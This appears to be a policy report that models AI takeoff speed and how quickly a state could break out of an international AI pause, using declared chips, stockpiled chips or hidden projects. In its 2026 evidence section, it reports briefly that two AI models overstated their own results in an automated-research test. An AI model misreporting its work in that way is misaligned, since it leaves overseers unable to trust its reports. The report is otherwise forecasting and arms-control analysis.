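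They rely on Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for estimates of r. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. Its central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles of a standard form. Preliminary work suggested that r was at least as high for language models as for computer vision.

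The range for computer vision alone runs from 0.8, where each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last and progress slows, to 2.4, where each takes a third less time and progress accelerates. Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is why Eth and Davidson think acceleration is more likely than not.

A fizzle could still be fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take roughly 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings would improve AI software about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this to a year of frontier AI progress today, including progress from hardware.

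These estimates count researchers but not the chips they use, and the computing power available for AI experiments has grown enormously. If more chips produced much of the progress that the estimates attribute to more researchers, the true r for a larger workforce on the same chips is lower than estimated.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) relies less on efficiency trends than on research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It estimates how quickly AI might gain this skill from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other tasks. It then tests whether better taste alone, with no extra chips or coding, would make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. This happened in 38 per cent of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20 per cent longer than the last.

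This result is less explosive than Eth and Davidson's, but it does not by itself imply a slow takeoff, because the full model also includes growing chip stocks and better automated coding, which both speed up takeoff.

### Forecasts of how long takeoff will last

Davidson and Houlden (2025) used the feedback equation to make a forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They ran the model many times, drawing values for three uncertain quantities from ranges they had chosen. The initial speed-up from fully automated research ranged from 2 to 32 times, and r ranged from 0.4 to 3.6. The third quantity was the distance to the limits of software, which matters because a loop that soon runs out of improvements cannot go far even if r is high.

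They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. The distance to the limits is the least certain input, because they based it on interviews about how far AI might surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In a later discussion, one of them accepted that the range should be much wider, with more probability on very dramatic intelligence explosions.

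The AI Futures Model starts earlier, with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. AI then acquires the research taste of the best human researcher, which makes human AI researchers obsolete. Later milestones are AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence. The last part takes months in some simulations, while in others the feedback loop of AI improving AI peters out and further progress has to wait for more chips.

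| Forecast | Part of takeoff covered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | From fully automated AI research onwards | About 60% for over three years' progress in under a year; about 20% for over ten years' |
| Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated Coder to superintelligence | 30% for under one year; 60% for under three |
| AI Futures Model, as Gan gives it in late 2026 | Automated Coder to AI that matches or beats top experts | Medians of 9 to 18 months; 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years |

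The rows cover different stretches, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, they follow a similar pattern: a takeoff of about a year is close to the middle of the forecasts, and one of many years is quite possible.

Lifland's figures combine the model with judgement. The model alone gave a 26 per cent chance of a takeoff of under one year and a 43 per cent chance of one under three. Lifland raised the second figure to 60 per cent, mainly because the model omits AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, treat better chip technology and greater chip production as separate feedback loops. Both take longer than changing software, so they affect the chance of a three-year takeoff much more than the chance of a three-month one.

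In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed the model so that a company has to train a new AI before it can use most of its software discoveries. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also assumed a 25 per cent chance that unknown delays would make the step from Automated Coder to top-expert AI take at least six months. But Halstead limited the longest takeoffs in many simulations, because the model still leaves out automated hardware research.

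A government should be cautious about relying on such a model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has criticised the AI Futures Model's forecast of when takeoff starts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model then had 33 parameters, compared with 8 in METR's own model. Changing one of the 33 could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The forecast of how long takeoff lasts is no firmer. Kokotajlo, who helped build the AI Futures Model, wrote in December 2025 that he trusted it less for takeoff speeds than for dates.

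The median of these forecasts is the wrong basis for a warning time, because an agreement designed around it would be too slow in about half of cases, and those are the cases in which a lead is most dangerous. Lifland gives a 30 per cent probability to a takeoff of less than a year, which is far too high to ignore. A government should at least check its warning time against a takeoff that fast, and justify any decision to accept failure in that case.

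The speed of takeoff may also depend on when it starts. In the December 2025 model, 17 per cent of all simulations had a feedback loop at least as strong as the fast one in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario. The share was 35 per cent among simulations in which AI surpassed human coders as early as 2027. Assumptions that bring takeoff forward also tend to make it faster. Kokotajlo was unsure that this is right, since a later takeoff would begin with far more chips. If it is right, an agreement signed in a hurry because takeoff has begun early should assume that the takeoff will be shorter.

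### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

The main objection to a takeoff driven by software is that even a million AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips stays the same, the extra researchers may spend their time waiting for experiments.

Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between researchers and chips is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for scarce chips. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are.

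If the elasticity is exactly 1, the case in between, doubling the AI workforce multiplies the pace of research by 2^β, where β is between 0 and 1. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − β) times as long as the last. With r at 1.5, the feedback loop accelerates only if β is above two-thirds. If β is one-half, each doubling takes 12 per cent longer than the one before, and the explosive lead in the worked example never develops.

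Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using data on staff, wages and research computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic calculation gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which means researchers could replace chips quite easily. The elasticity fell to about zero when they assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the frontier models of the day, so that each experiment needs more computing power as models grow. Data from four companies over a decade are too limited to settle which estimate is right.

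Later work supports the objection with different evidence. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. In small experiments, the innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computation. So part of the past progress in software happened only because companies were also buying more chips, and we should not expect an AI workforce with a fixed number of chips to sustain the historical rate.

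Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments less computationally demanding. If every doubling of software halves the computation an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. The number of experiments then grows in step with the workforce, and the original equation holds again. This works well if small experiments are a good guide to large models, but badly if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of frontier models, which keeps increasing as software improves.

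Lifland expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to adapt by moving towards research that needs less computation. Better research taste also gets more out of each experiment. The AI Futures Model includes a limited supply of chips for experiments, and 38 per cent of its simulations still accelerate through taste alone.

The objection seems strong enough to make a takeoff of two or three months unlikely. It is weaker against a takeoff of a year or two, because companies will keep adding chips over that time. In Gan's model, the second half of takeoff takes three months even though returns to chips diminish steeply. The dispute also matters for what an agreement should limit. Limiting chips directly restrains the feedback loop if they are the bottleneck, but otherwise a violator could make a lot of progress with a modest number of them.

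### Evidence from 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) used these data to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Under standard scaling laws, the decline should have slowed, because each further reduction in loss takes more computation than the last.

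This is the best public sign so far that progress at a leading company has sped up, but it does not show that r is above 1. Calculating r requires knowing how fast both research effort and results grew. The speed-up could come from AI assistance, but also from more chips, better data or a single large discovery. Unlike a single discovery, which would raise the curve once, a feedback loop would keep making it steeper.

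In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested research ability directly by asking two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they could invent one.

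The two findings are compatible if AI is speeding up the engineering while people still supply the important ideas. The loop would then not yet be closed, because people have to decide which of the additional experiments are worth running. The number of good researchers does not grow in step with software improvements.

Measurements of the engineering speed-up vary a lot. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put it at 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, which suspects that employees overestimate. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thinks was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated the speed-up at 2 times. He expected the part above 1 to double every five months and thought the Automated Coder would mean a speed-up of about 20 times. On those numbers,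 the Automated Coder would arrive 21 months later, in the spring of 2028.

Broader tests of AI capability give conflicting results on whether progress is accelerating. In a 2026 review, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported that Anthropic's own tests showed a steeper trend beginning with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. There is stronger evidence for an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found one around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. However, one of its four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

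Progress looks faster by METR's measure, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. IFP cites a doubling time of about seven months, and *METR Time Horizons* reports a newer estimate of about three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025. These figures describe coding, where AI is further along than in the rest of AI research.

The evidence on research taste is thinner and more divided. IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 per cent. In early results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. The models did poorly on Epoch's October test, even though it also had a clear score. This may be because the test required a new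 method good enough to match a recent advance by specialists, which is closer to what the feedback loop needs.

Together, the results suggest that AI has sped up AI research but cannot yet do it alone. A government could reasonably treat takeoff as close, and perhaps as already begun in the engineering part of that research, but it could not yet estimate r from the data. The most useful new evidence would be a company's record of its research inputs, including chips, staff and AI labour, alongside the improvement in its software.

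### The current gap between the United States and China

The latest measured gap is about seven months, close to the estimates of six and eight months mentioned earlier. The AI Futures Project cited this figure in August 2026 from an analysis using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

An index can only cover models that people outside the company can test. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and released it on 7 April, so for six weeks its best internal model was ahead of its best public one. Chinese companies may also hold models back, but if they do so for less time, the true gap between the two countries is somewhat longer than the measured one. During a takeoff, the unmeasured part of the gap could become larger than the measured part, because a leader would have good reasons to use its best AI for research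 before selling it.

If r is well above 1, a small error in the gap in months also becomes a large error in the estimated lead. In the worked example, a gap of seven months instead of six puts the leader about 200 times ahead at month 13.1, instead of 137 times. The follower's computing power matters too. The AI Futures Project considers 12 per cent a reasonable guess for China's share of the world's AI computing power. With so much less computing power, a Chinese follower would take longer over every doubling rather than repeat the American path seven months later, unless it could copy what the leader had learned.

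## Estimating how quickly a party could break out with declared compute

The fastest way to break out is to use the data centres that both sides already know about. During a pause, companies use the chips in these data centres to serve customers and do safety research. A government that decided to cheat could tell its companies to resume forbidden research from the models they had when the pause began. It would not need to buy chips, build data centres or find more electricity, so the breakout time would depend mainly on how fast the research went. The government would also have to deceive or expel the inspectors, but that would mostly affect how soon the other side found out.

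### How long a follower needs to catch a paused leader

A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning the ideas and models it copies from the leader. Copying works best when the leader is far ahead, because there is more to copy. In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after

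T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

months. T* is the catch-up time and ln is the natural logarithm. δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose the follower is six months behind, has been keeping pace, and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. The formula then gives u as about 3.9 and δ as about 13.3 per cent. If the gap is 100 units, diffusion at first closes 13.3 units a month and the follower's own research closes 3.4. At that combined speed the follower would close the gap in six months, matching its six-month lag, but it takes 12 because there is less left to copy as the gap shrinks.

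| Months after the leader stops | Gap remaining | Closed by diffusion, per month | Closed by own research, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

The 12 months in this example come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It expects catching up to take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and use algorithms that Americans discovered. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo also cites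 leaks and probable espionage, and concludes that slowing American progress would be the most effective way to slow China's.

Catch-up takes a year only if the follower depends heavily on the leader. Diffusion has to supply 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, 80 per cent if it is six months and 58 per cent if it is eight months. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, which amounts to assuming that it could keep up its present pace without any American ideas. The breakout time therefore varies by a factor of two depending on how much Chinese progress comes from the United States, which nobody has measured directly.

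The formula also assumes that the leader stops completely. Under a rising ceiling like Plan A's, the leader keeps advancing while a cheating follower tries to catch up. Gan shows that the follower never passes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, which is 3.4 units a month in the example. If the ceiling rises by 5 units a month, the gap shrinks from 100 units towards 12 and then holds steady. If it rises by only 2, the follower passes the leader after about 18 months. Cheating does harm even when the ceiling rises by 5, because if the leader stopped when it was 12 units ahead, the follower would need only three months to pass it.

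### Why the time shrinks during a pause

While both countries comply with a pause, the gap between their best models stays the same. But factories keep delivering chips, and under Gan's assumptions about chips, each country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore closes the gap faster.

The full version of the model includes this growth and also lets better AI speed up research. It is fitted to the same six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time, but diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month instead of 13.3. The follower takes 12 months to catch up if it cheats from the first day, 8.61 months if it starts cheating after one year, and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

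After two years the follower's own research is four times as fast, but its catch-up time has only roughly halved, because the model assumes that extra chips don't speed up diffusion. This limit wouldn't apply to a follower that copied nothing. If such a follower also had as many chips as the leader, its catch-up time would fall from 4.4 months at the start to 1.2 months after two years.

A fixed standard for detection can therefore become unsafe even if the balance between the two countries doesn't visibly change. Suppose inspectors can reliably find a violation within ten months. If the follower begins cheating at the start of the pause, it takes twelve months to pass the leader, which leaves at least two months to respond. If it begins a year later, it takes only 8.6 months, and the inspectors could report the violation more than a month too late.

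Setting an end date for a pause limits the danger of a breakout. In Gan's 36-month pause, a follower that starts cheating after month 31.8 can't pass the leader before the leader resumes work on schedule. A halt with no end date, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, has no such cut-off, so the time needed to break out would keep falling as long as chips accumulated.

The model may underestimate how much the follower learns from the leader during the pause, because it assumes that copying begins only when the follower starts to cheat. The follower's researchers could legally spend two years reading the leader's papers and studying its public models, then use everything they had learned as soon as they started to cheat. In the extreme case, they would close the gap almost immediately. Plan A makes this more likely because it requires companies to publish their research.

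### Breakout by a leader or an equal

A leader or an equal has nobody to catch, so its breakout time depends on how much progress counts as decisive. Let Δ be that progress, counted in months from the start of a full-speed takeoff. In Gan's model, a violator that begins d months into the pause needs

τ = (1/γ) ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1)e^(−γd)]

months, where τ is the breakout time, e is the base of natural logarithms and γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity. If capacity doubles every year, γ is (ln 2)/12, or about 0.058.

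If Δ = 12 and d = 24, e^(γΔ) is 2 because capacity doubles in 12 months, so the term in round brackets is 1. Capacity doubles twice during the 24-month pause, so e^(−γd) is one-quarter. The breakout time is therefore ln(1.25) divided by 0.058, or 3.86 months.

The result is easy to check. In the first year of a normal takeoff, research capacity rises from 1 to 2, and the year's work adds up to 17.3 months of research at the starting capacity. Two years into the pause, capacity is 4, so the same work takes 17.3 ÷ 4 = 4.3 months, or slightly less because chips keep arriving in the meantime. The formula accounts for AI getting better at research during the breakout, since the violator passes through the same capability levels as in a normal takeoff.

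The table compares a follower's breakout with that of a leader or an equal, in months.

| Breakout begins | Follower passes the leader | Leader or equal gains 6 months of progress | Gains 12 months | Completes the 18-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| After 12 months | 8.61 | 3.26 | 7.02 | 11.24 |
| After 24 months | 5.74 | 1.71 | 3.86 | 6.52 |

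If 12 months of progress is decisive, the leader and the follower take equally long to break out on the first day, but the leader is faster on every later date because it relies entirely on its own research, all of which speeds up as chips accumulate. Inspections just fast enough to catch a Chinese follower would then be too slow to catch an American leader. If only completing the takeoff is decisive, the follower breaks out faster on every date.

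Gan measures the leader's progress from where the leader paused, but the follower may care about the total lead. An American programme that is already six months ahead needs only six more months of progress to reach a 12-month lead. By the same formula, that progress would take 3.3 months after a one-year pause and 1.7 months after a two-year pause. Gan's main example avoids this problem by fixing the leader's breakout time at 12 months, an assumption that later affects how much monitoring the agreement needs.

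A leader's breakout is also harder to reverse. The leader keeps its pace as it pulls away because it was never copying anyone, whereas a follower that passes the leader slows down because it has nobody left to copy. The leader's rival would have to restart from behind, probably with less access to the leader's ideas than before, because the leader did the new work in secret.

Over a long agreement, the figures for equal rivals may come to apply to both countries, replacing the comfortable 12 months that a dependent follower needs. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), by Tom Davidson, points out that Plan A would bring China much closer to the United States. China's computing power would grow from a tenth of the US level to more than half of it by 2040. China could also use the published algorithms.

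### Assumed and measured inputs

These breakout times are estimates from a calibration that Gan describes as illustrative. Most of its inputs are either assumptions or judgements taken from the AI Futures Project.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's head start | 6 months | Judgement, close to the measured gap of about seven months |
| Catch-up time if the leader stops | 12 months | Judgement |
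| Length of a full-speed takeoff | 18 months | Example figure |
| Growth in chips | Doubling every 6 months | Assumption |
| Effect of chips on research | Four times the chips, twice the pace | Assumption |
| Research speed-up from better AI during takeoff | Tenfold | Assumption |
| Gap closed by diffusion | 10.6 per cent a month | Fitted to the head start and catch-up time |
| Progress required for a decisive lead | 6, 12 or 18 months' worth | Choice |

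The AI Futures Project offered the 18-month takeoff "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed. When Gan doubles the takeoff's length to 36 months, the follower's catch-up time after two years of pause barely changes, from 5.74 to 5.80 months. This is less reassuring than it looks because Gan refits the longer case so that catch-up still takes 12 months at the start, and the test therefore does not vary the most important input, the initial catch-up time.

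For a party that is ahead or level, takeoff length affects the breakout time through the choice of Δ. Six months of progress covers a third of an 18-month takeoff but two-thirds of a nine-month one, so it would bring the violator much closer to superintelligence in the faster takeoff. A government that fears a fast takeoff should therefore choose a smaller Δ, treating a lead of fewer months as decisive, which shortens the breakout time.

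The 12-month catch-up time is also hard to reconcile with estimates of Chinese computing power. In the model, catch-up takes that long if the follower's own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace. Under the model's rule about chips, a follower would reach that pace with 1.7 per cent of the leader's chips, and China has far more. With a tenth of the leader's chips, a follower's research would run at 32 per cent of the leader's pace.

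Gan also considers stronger followers that start six months behind. At the start of the pause, a follower whose own research runs at 27 per cent of the leader's pace would need 9.1 months to catch up, and one at 42 per cent would need 7.6 months. After two years of pause, they would need about 3.6 and 2.6 months. China would fall between the two cases, unless its companies use their chips much less productively than American companies do. A catch-up time of about eight months at the start of the pause is therefore more consistent with the model's assumptions than 12 months, and a cautious government should use eight months or less.

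### Stored chips and banned techniques

Gan's main example covers a three-year pause, but Plan A would hold back AI software progress from about 2030 while the world's stock of chips kept growing until 2040. Davidson compares the accumulated chips to dry tinder because, if the agreement failed, they could make the software feedback loop run tens or hundreds of times faster than it would have in 2030. A year's progress might then take two weeks or a single day.

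The multipliers come from two steps. The first is the growth of the chip stock, which Davidson takes from a supplement to Plan A. The stock grows about fivefold a year until the end of 2033, and then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year. By the start of 2033 it is about 126 times its 2030 size, and by 2040 it has grown by a further factor of about 80. Davidson rounds both factors to 100, which gives a total increase of about 10,000-fold.

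The second step uses an estimate, which Davidson attributes to the AI Futures Project, that ten times as many chips make the explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase in chips by 2033 is two factors of ten, so the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. By 2040 it would be 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to about 600.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the second step. Gan assumes that ten times as many chips make research only 3.2 times as fast, which is less favourable to a violator.

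| Year | Chips compared with 2030 | Speed-up in Davidson's calculation | A one-year explosion then takes | Speed-up under Gan's assumption | A one-year explosion then takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100 times | 25 times | 15 days | 10 times | 37 days |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours | 100 times | 4 days |

Kokotajlo, who helped write Plan A, gave a more cautious estimate in an 80,000 Hours interview. A country that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might, after a few years of accumulation, be about a month away by 2033. The figure is rough, but it is close to the result under Gan's assumption.

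The figures for 2040 are much less certain. Davidson's method gives a speed-up of about 240 times if chip growth after 2033 is at the bottom of Plan A's range, and about 1,600 times if it is at the top. The method also assumes, though nobody has been able to test this, that each tenfold increase in the scale of research helps as much as the last, up to 10,000 times today's scale.

World totals also hide how much faster computing power grows in China than in the United States. On Davidson's figures, America's share of world computing power falls from 80 to 35 per cent between the start of the deal and 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 per cent. The American stock therefore grows about 4,400-fold and the Chinese stock about 25,000-fold. With the same factor of five, an American explosion would be about 350 times faster than one on America's original chips, and a Chinese explosion about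 1,200 times faster than one on China's. A Chinese explosion would still be somewhat slower than an American one in 2040, but by far less than in 2030.

It is also uncertain whether there would be an explosion for the stored chips to speed up. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives only about a 60 per cent chance that software progress would keep accelerating once AI had taken over the research. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion in 2030, the stock built up during the agreement could remove that shortage. Davidson considers this the case in which Plan A does most harm, because it would create a danger that the world would otherwise have avoided.

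A violator could gain another advantage by using banned techniques. Under Plan A, companies can develop new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A violator could adopt all the banned ones almost immediately. Davidson doesn't estimate how much this would help. In the formula for equal rivals, it would reduce, on the first day, the progress the violator still had to make. Limits on chips would not remove this advantage, because researchers in every country would already know the techniques.

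As chips and published techniques spread, more companies and countries could also attempt a breakout. Davidson worries that this would make the agreement unstable even among governments that would rather keep it. A government that thought a rival could reach superintelligence within a week would have a strong motive to start first.

### How far experiments limit the speed

A breakout lasting a day is hard to believe, because some research takes time however many chips are available. If an experiment takes a week, researchers with a thousand times as many chips can run a thousand such experiments at once, but they must still wait a week before they can build on any of the results. They also often can't see the next problem until they have solved the last one.

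If unavoidable waiting makes up a share s of the original year, and everything else speeds up by a factor of m, the explosion takes s + (1 − s)/m years. The values of s below are invented, since nobody has measured it.

| Unavoidable waiting in a one-year explosion | Time with a 25-fold speed-up | Time with a 625-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 2 per cent (about a week) | 22 days | 8 days |
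| 10 per cent (about five weeks) | 50 days | 37 days |
| 25 per cent (about three months) | 102 days | 92 days |

Five week-long training runs, each depending on the one before, would be enough to put an explosion in the 10 per cent row. In that row, the chips added between 2033 and 2040 shorten the breakout by less than two weeks. Beyond some point, storing more chips hardly shortens it further.

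A violator could reduce the waiting somewhat by splitting each training run across more chips, choosing experiments that finish quickly, and trying many designs at once. It could also use the years of the pause to plan the sequence of experiments and do the lawful ones in advance. These measures have limits because the violator would still have to train new AI systems to use most of its discoveries, as the revised AI Futures Model assumes. For the 2030s, it therefore seems more reasonable to assume that a breakout would take several weeks than a day. That is still far shorter than any time in Gan's main example.

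Today, building factories and weapons would add to these times. But Plan A projects robots and automated industry on a very large scale by the mid-2030s, which could make construction much faster too. An agreement that lets both chips and robots accumulate can't rely on slow construction to provide the missing warning time.

### How Plan A's authors respond

The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, acknowledges that unused computing power in stored chips could cause a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolved. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (August 2026), an essay by one of the plan's co-authors, says this could easily create more risk than having no slowdown at all. The essay also cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within its first ten years. On that estimate, a race using the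 stored chips is one of the likelier ways for the plan to fail.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* still argues for letting the stock of chips grow, because governments can count and guard chips, whereas better algorithms leak to hidden projects. More chips would also let developers use designs that are less efficient but easier to monitor, and would provide more AI labour for safety research. Davidson would instead begin by limiting hardware. The choice between these approaches is a matter for the terms of the agreement.

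*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* addresses the speed of a breakout by proposing to make the new chips easy to destroy. If the agreement collapsed, each country would lose the chips built since the agreement began and fall back on an agreed reserve, roughly in proportion to what it had before. The paper doesn't dispute Davidson's multipliers or discuss how long experiments take. Its proposal relies on the two sides returning to something like their position in 2030, when a race would have been slower.

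The chips would have to be gone before the violator finished using them. Davidson points out that the violator could keep sending copies of its newest models and algorithms to a safe place during the breakout, then continue with its reserve chips. Both countries would still know every technique published since 2030, so a race on the old number of chips would start from better software and probably take less time than the race the agreement had prevented.

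## Estimating how long a hidden project would take

A country can also break out with chips it never declared. A hidden project has far fewer chips than the declared data centres, so its research is slower. But it can start on the agreement's first day and continue for years while inspectors find nothing wrong at the sites they visit. Its breakout time depends on how many chips it has and how much help it gets from research done elsewhere.

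### How many chips could stay hidden

The usual unit for these estimates is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A expects to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records can lead to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan for a podcast, say that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

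The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI computing power China could divert if it began a year before the deal. It assumes that China runs the project competently and the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

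The hidden Chinese project in the scenario itself is smaller. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one author gives it about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The table uses that world total to convert between shares and chips. It compares research speeds using Gan's assumption that quadrupling the chips doubles the pace of research.

| Estimate | Share of world total | H100-equivalents | Research speed compared with the scenario's project |
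|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 | 1 |
| Supplement, median | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 1.7 times |
| Supplement, 80% interval | 0.1–1.4% | 200,000–2.8 million | 0.6–2.4 times |
| All chips the planners don't expect to locate | 1.5% | 3 million | 2.4 times |

On Davidson's figures, China has 8 per cent of the world's AI computing power when the deal begins. Hiding 1.5 per cent of the world total would therefore mean hiding nearly a fifth of China's computing power, while hiding 500,000 H100-equivalents would mean hiding about 3 per cent of it.

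Recent smuggling suggests that the absolute numbers are realistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in violation of American export controls through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. The smuggling shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can move outside official channels, but it doesn't show how many China would hide under an agreement, since China might declare these chips.

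A single hidden site would probably be smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government actively concealed them. By Gan's rule, a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 2.2 times as long as the one in the scenario.

Even the scenario's project is large by the standards of a strict halt. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent of that speed, 500,000 of them would take less than an hour and a half to pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a training run. The project would be slow only compared with what the leading companies could have done without an agreement.

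### The plan's estimate of the time

The AI Futures Project combines its estimate of diverted chips with its model of AI progress and a separate estimate of the chance of detection. It estimates that a hidden project using the unlocated 1.5 per cent would take more than a decade, as mentioned earlier.

One reader of *AI 2040* found this hard to believe and asked why a hidden project would need more than ten years to do one year's work. By the reader's reckoning, the scenario's hidden project surpasses human experts in every field in about 2043 and reaches superintelligence a year later. In the version where everyone races, superintelligence arrives in 2031, about a year after the pause would have taken full effect. The author replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and the hidden project has very little. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be used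 for AI research, so the project would have 1/200 as many as all legal AI research combined.

In another reply to readers, the project estimates around a 10 per cent chance that a hidden project surpasses human experts before 2040 without being detected. It estimates about a 50 per cent chance that the agreement collapses or seriously decays.

The 10 per cent seems to depend on inspectors finding the project as well as on the project being slow. If 500,000 H100-equivalents take about 13 years from 2030, as the reader's dates imply, Gan's rule gives about seven and a half years for the supplement's median of 1.5 million, so the project would reach its goal before 2040. The authors stress that the median does not account for detection. They think inspectors would very likely find a project of the scenario's size, and they are even more confident about detection by 2040 because they expect better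 technology, including lie detectors. In the discussion, one of them put the chance of such lie detectors in this scenario at about two-thirds.

*Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain substantially uncertain. In its scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can automate AI engineering. The paper says that starting at that milestone or later would make hidden projects much more worrying, because the stronger models would already exist.

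### A check using Gan's equations

Gan does not consider a hidden project with a fixed stock of chips, but the equations for research speed allow a rough check. Suppose the project starts when AI has just automated AI engineering. It keeps the same chips throughout and gets no outside help, such as published algorithms, stolen models or new hardware.

An open, full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, and the leader's research capacity grows at the same rate as before (γ = 0.0578 a month). Measured in months of research at the starting capacity, the work adds up to

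(e^(18γ) − 1) / γ = (2.83 − 1) / 0.0578 = 31.7 months

A leader whose chip stock stayed fixed would therefore take 31.7 months. Research speed rises with the square root of the number of chips, so a project with 1/N of the leader's research chips takes √N times as long:

- With 1/30 of the chips, it takes 31.7 × √30 = 173 months, or about 14 years.
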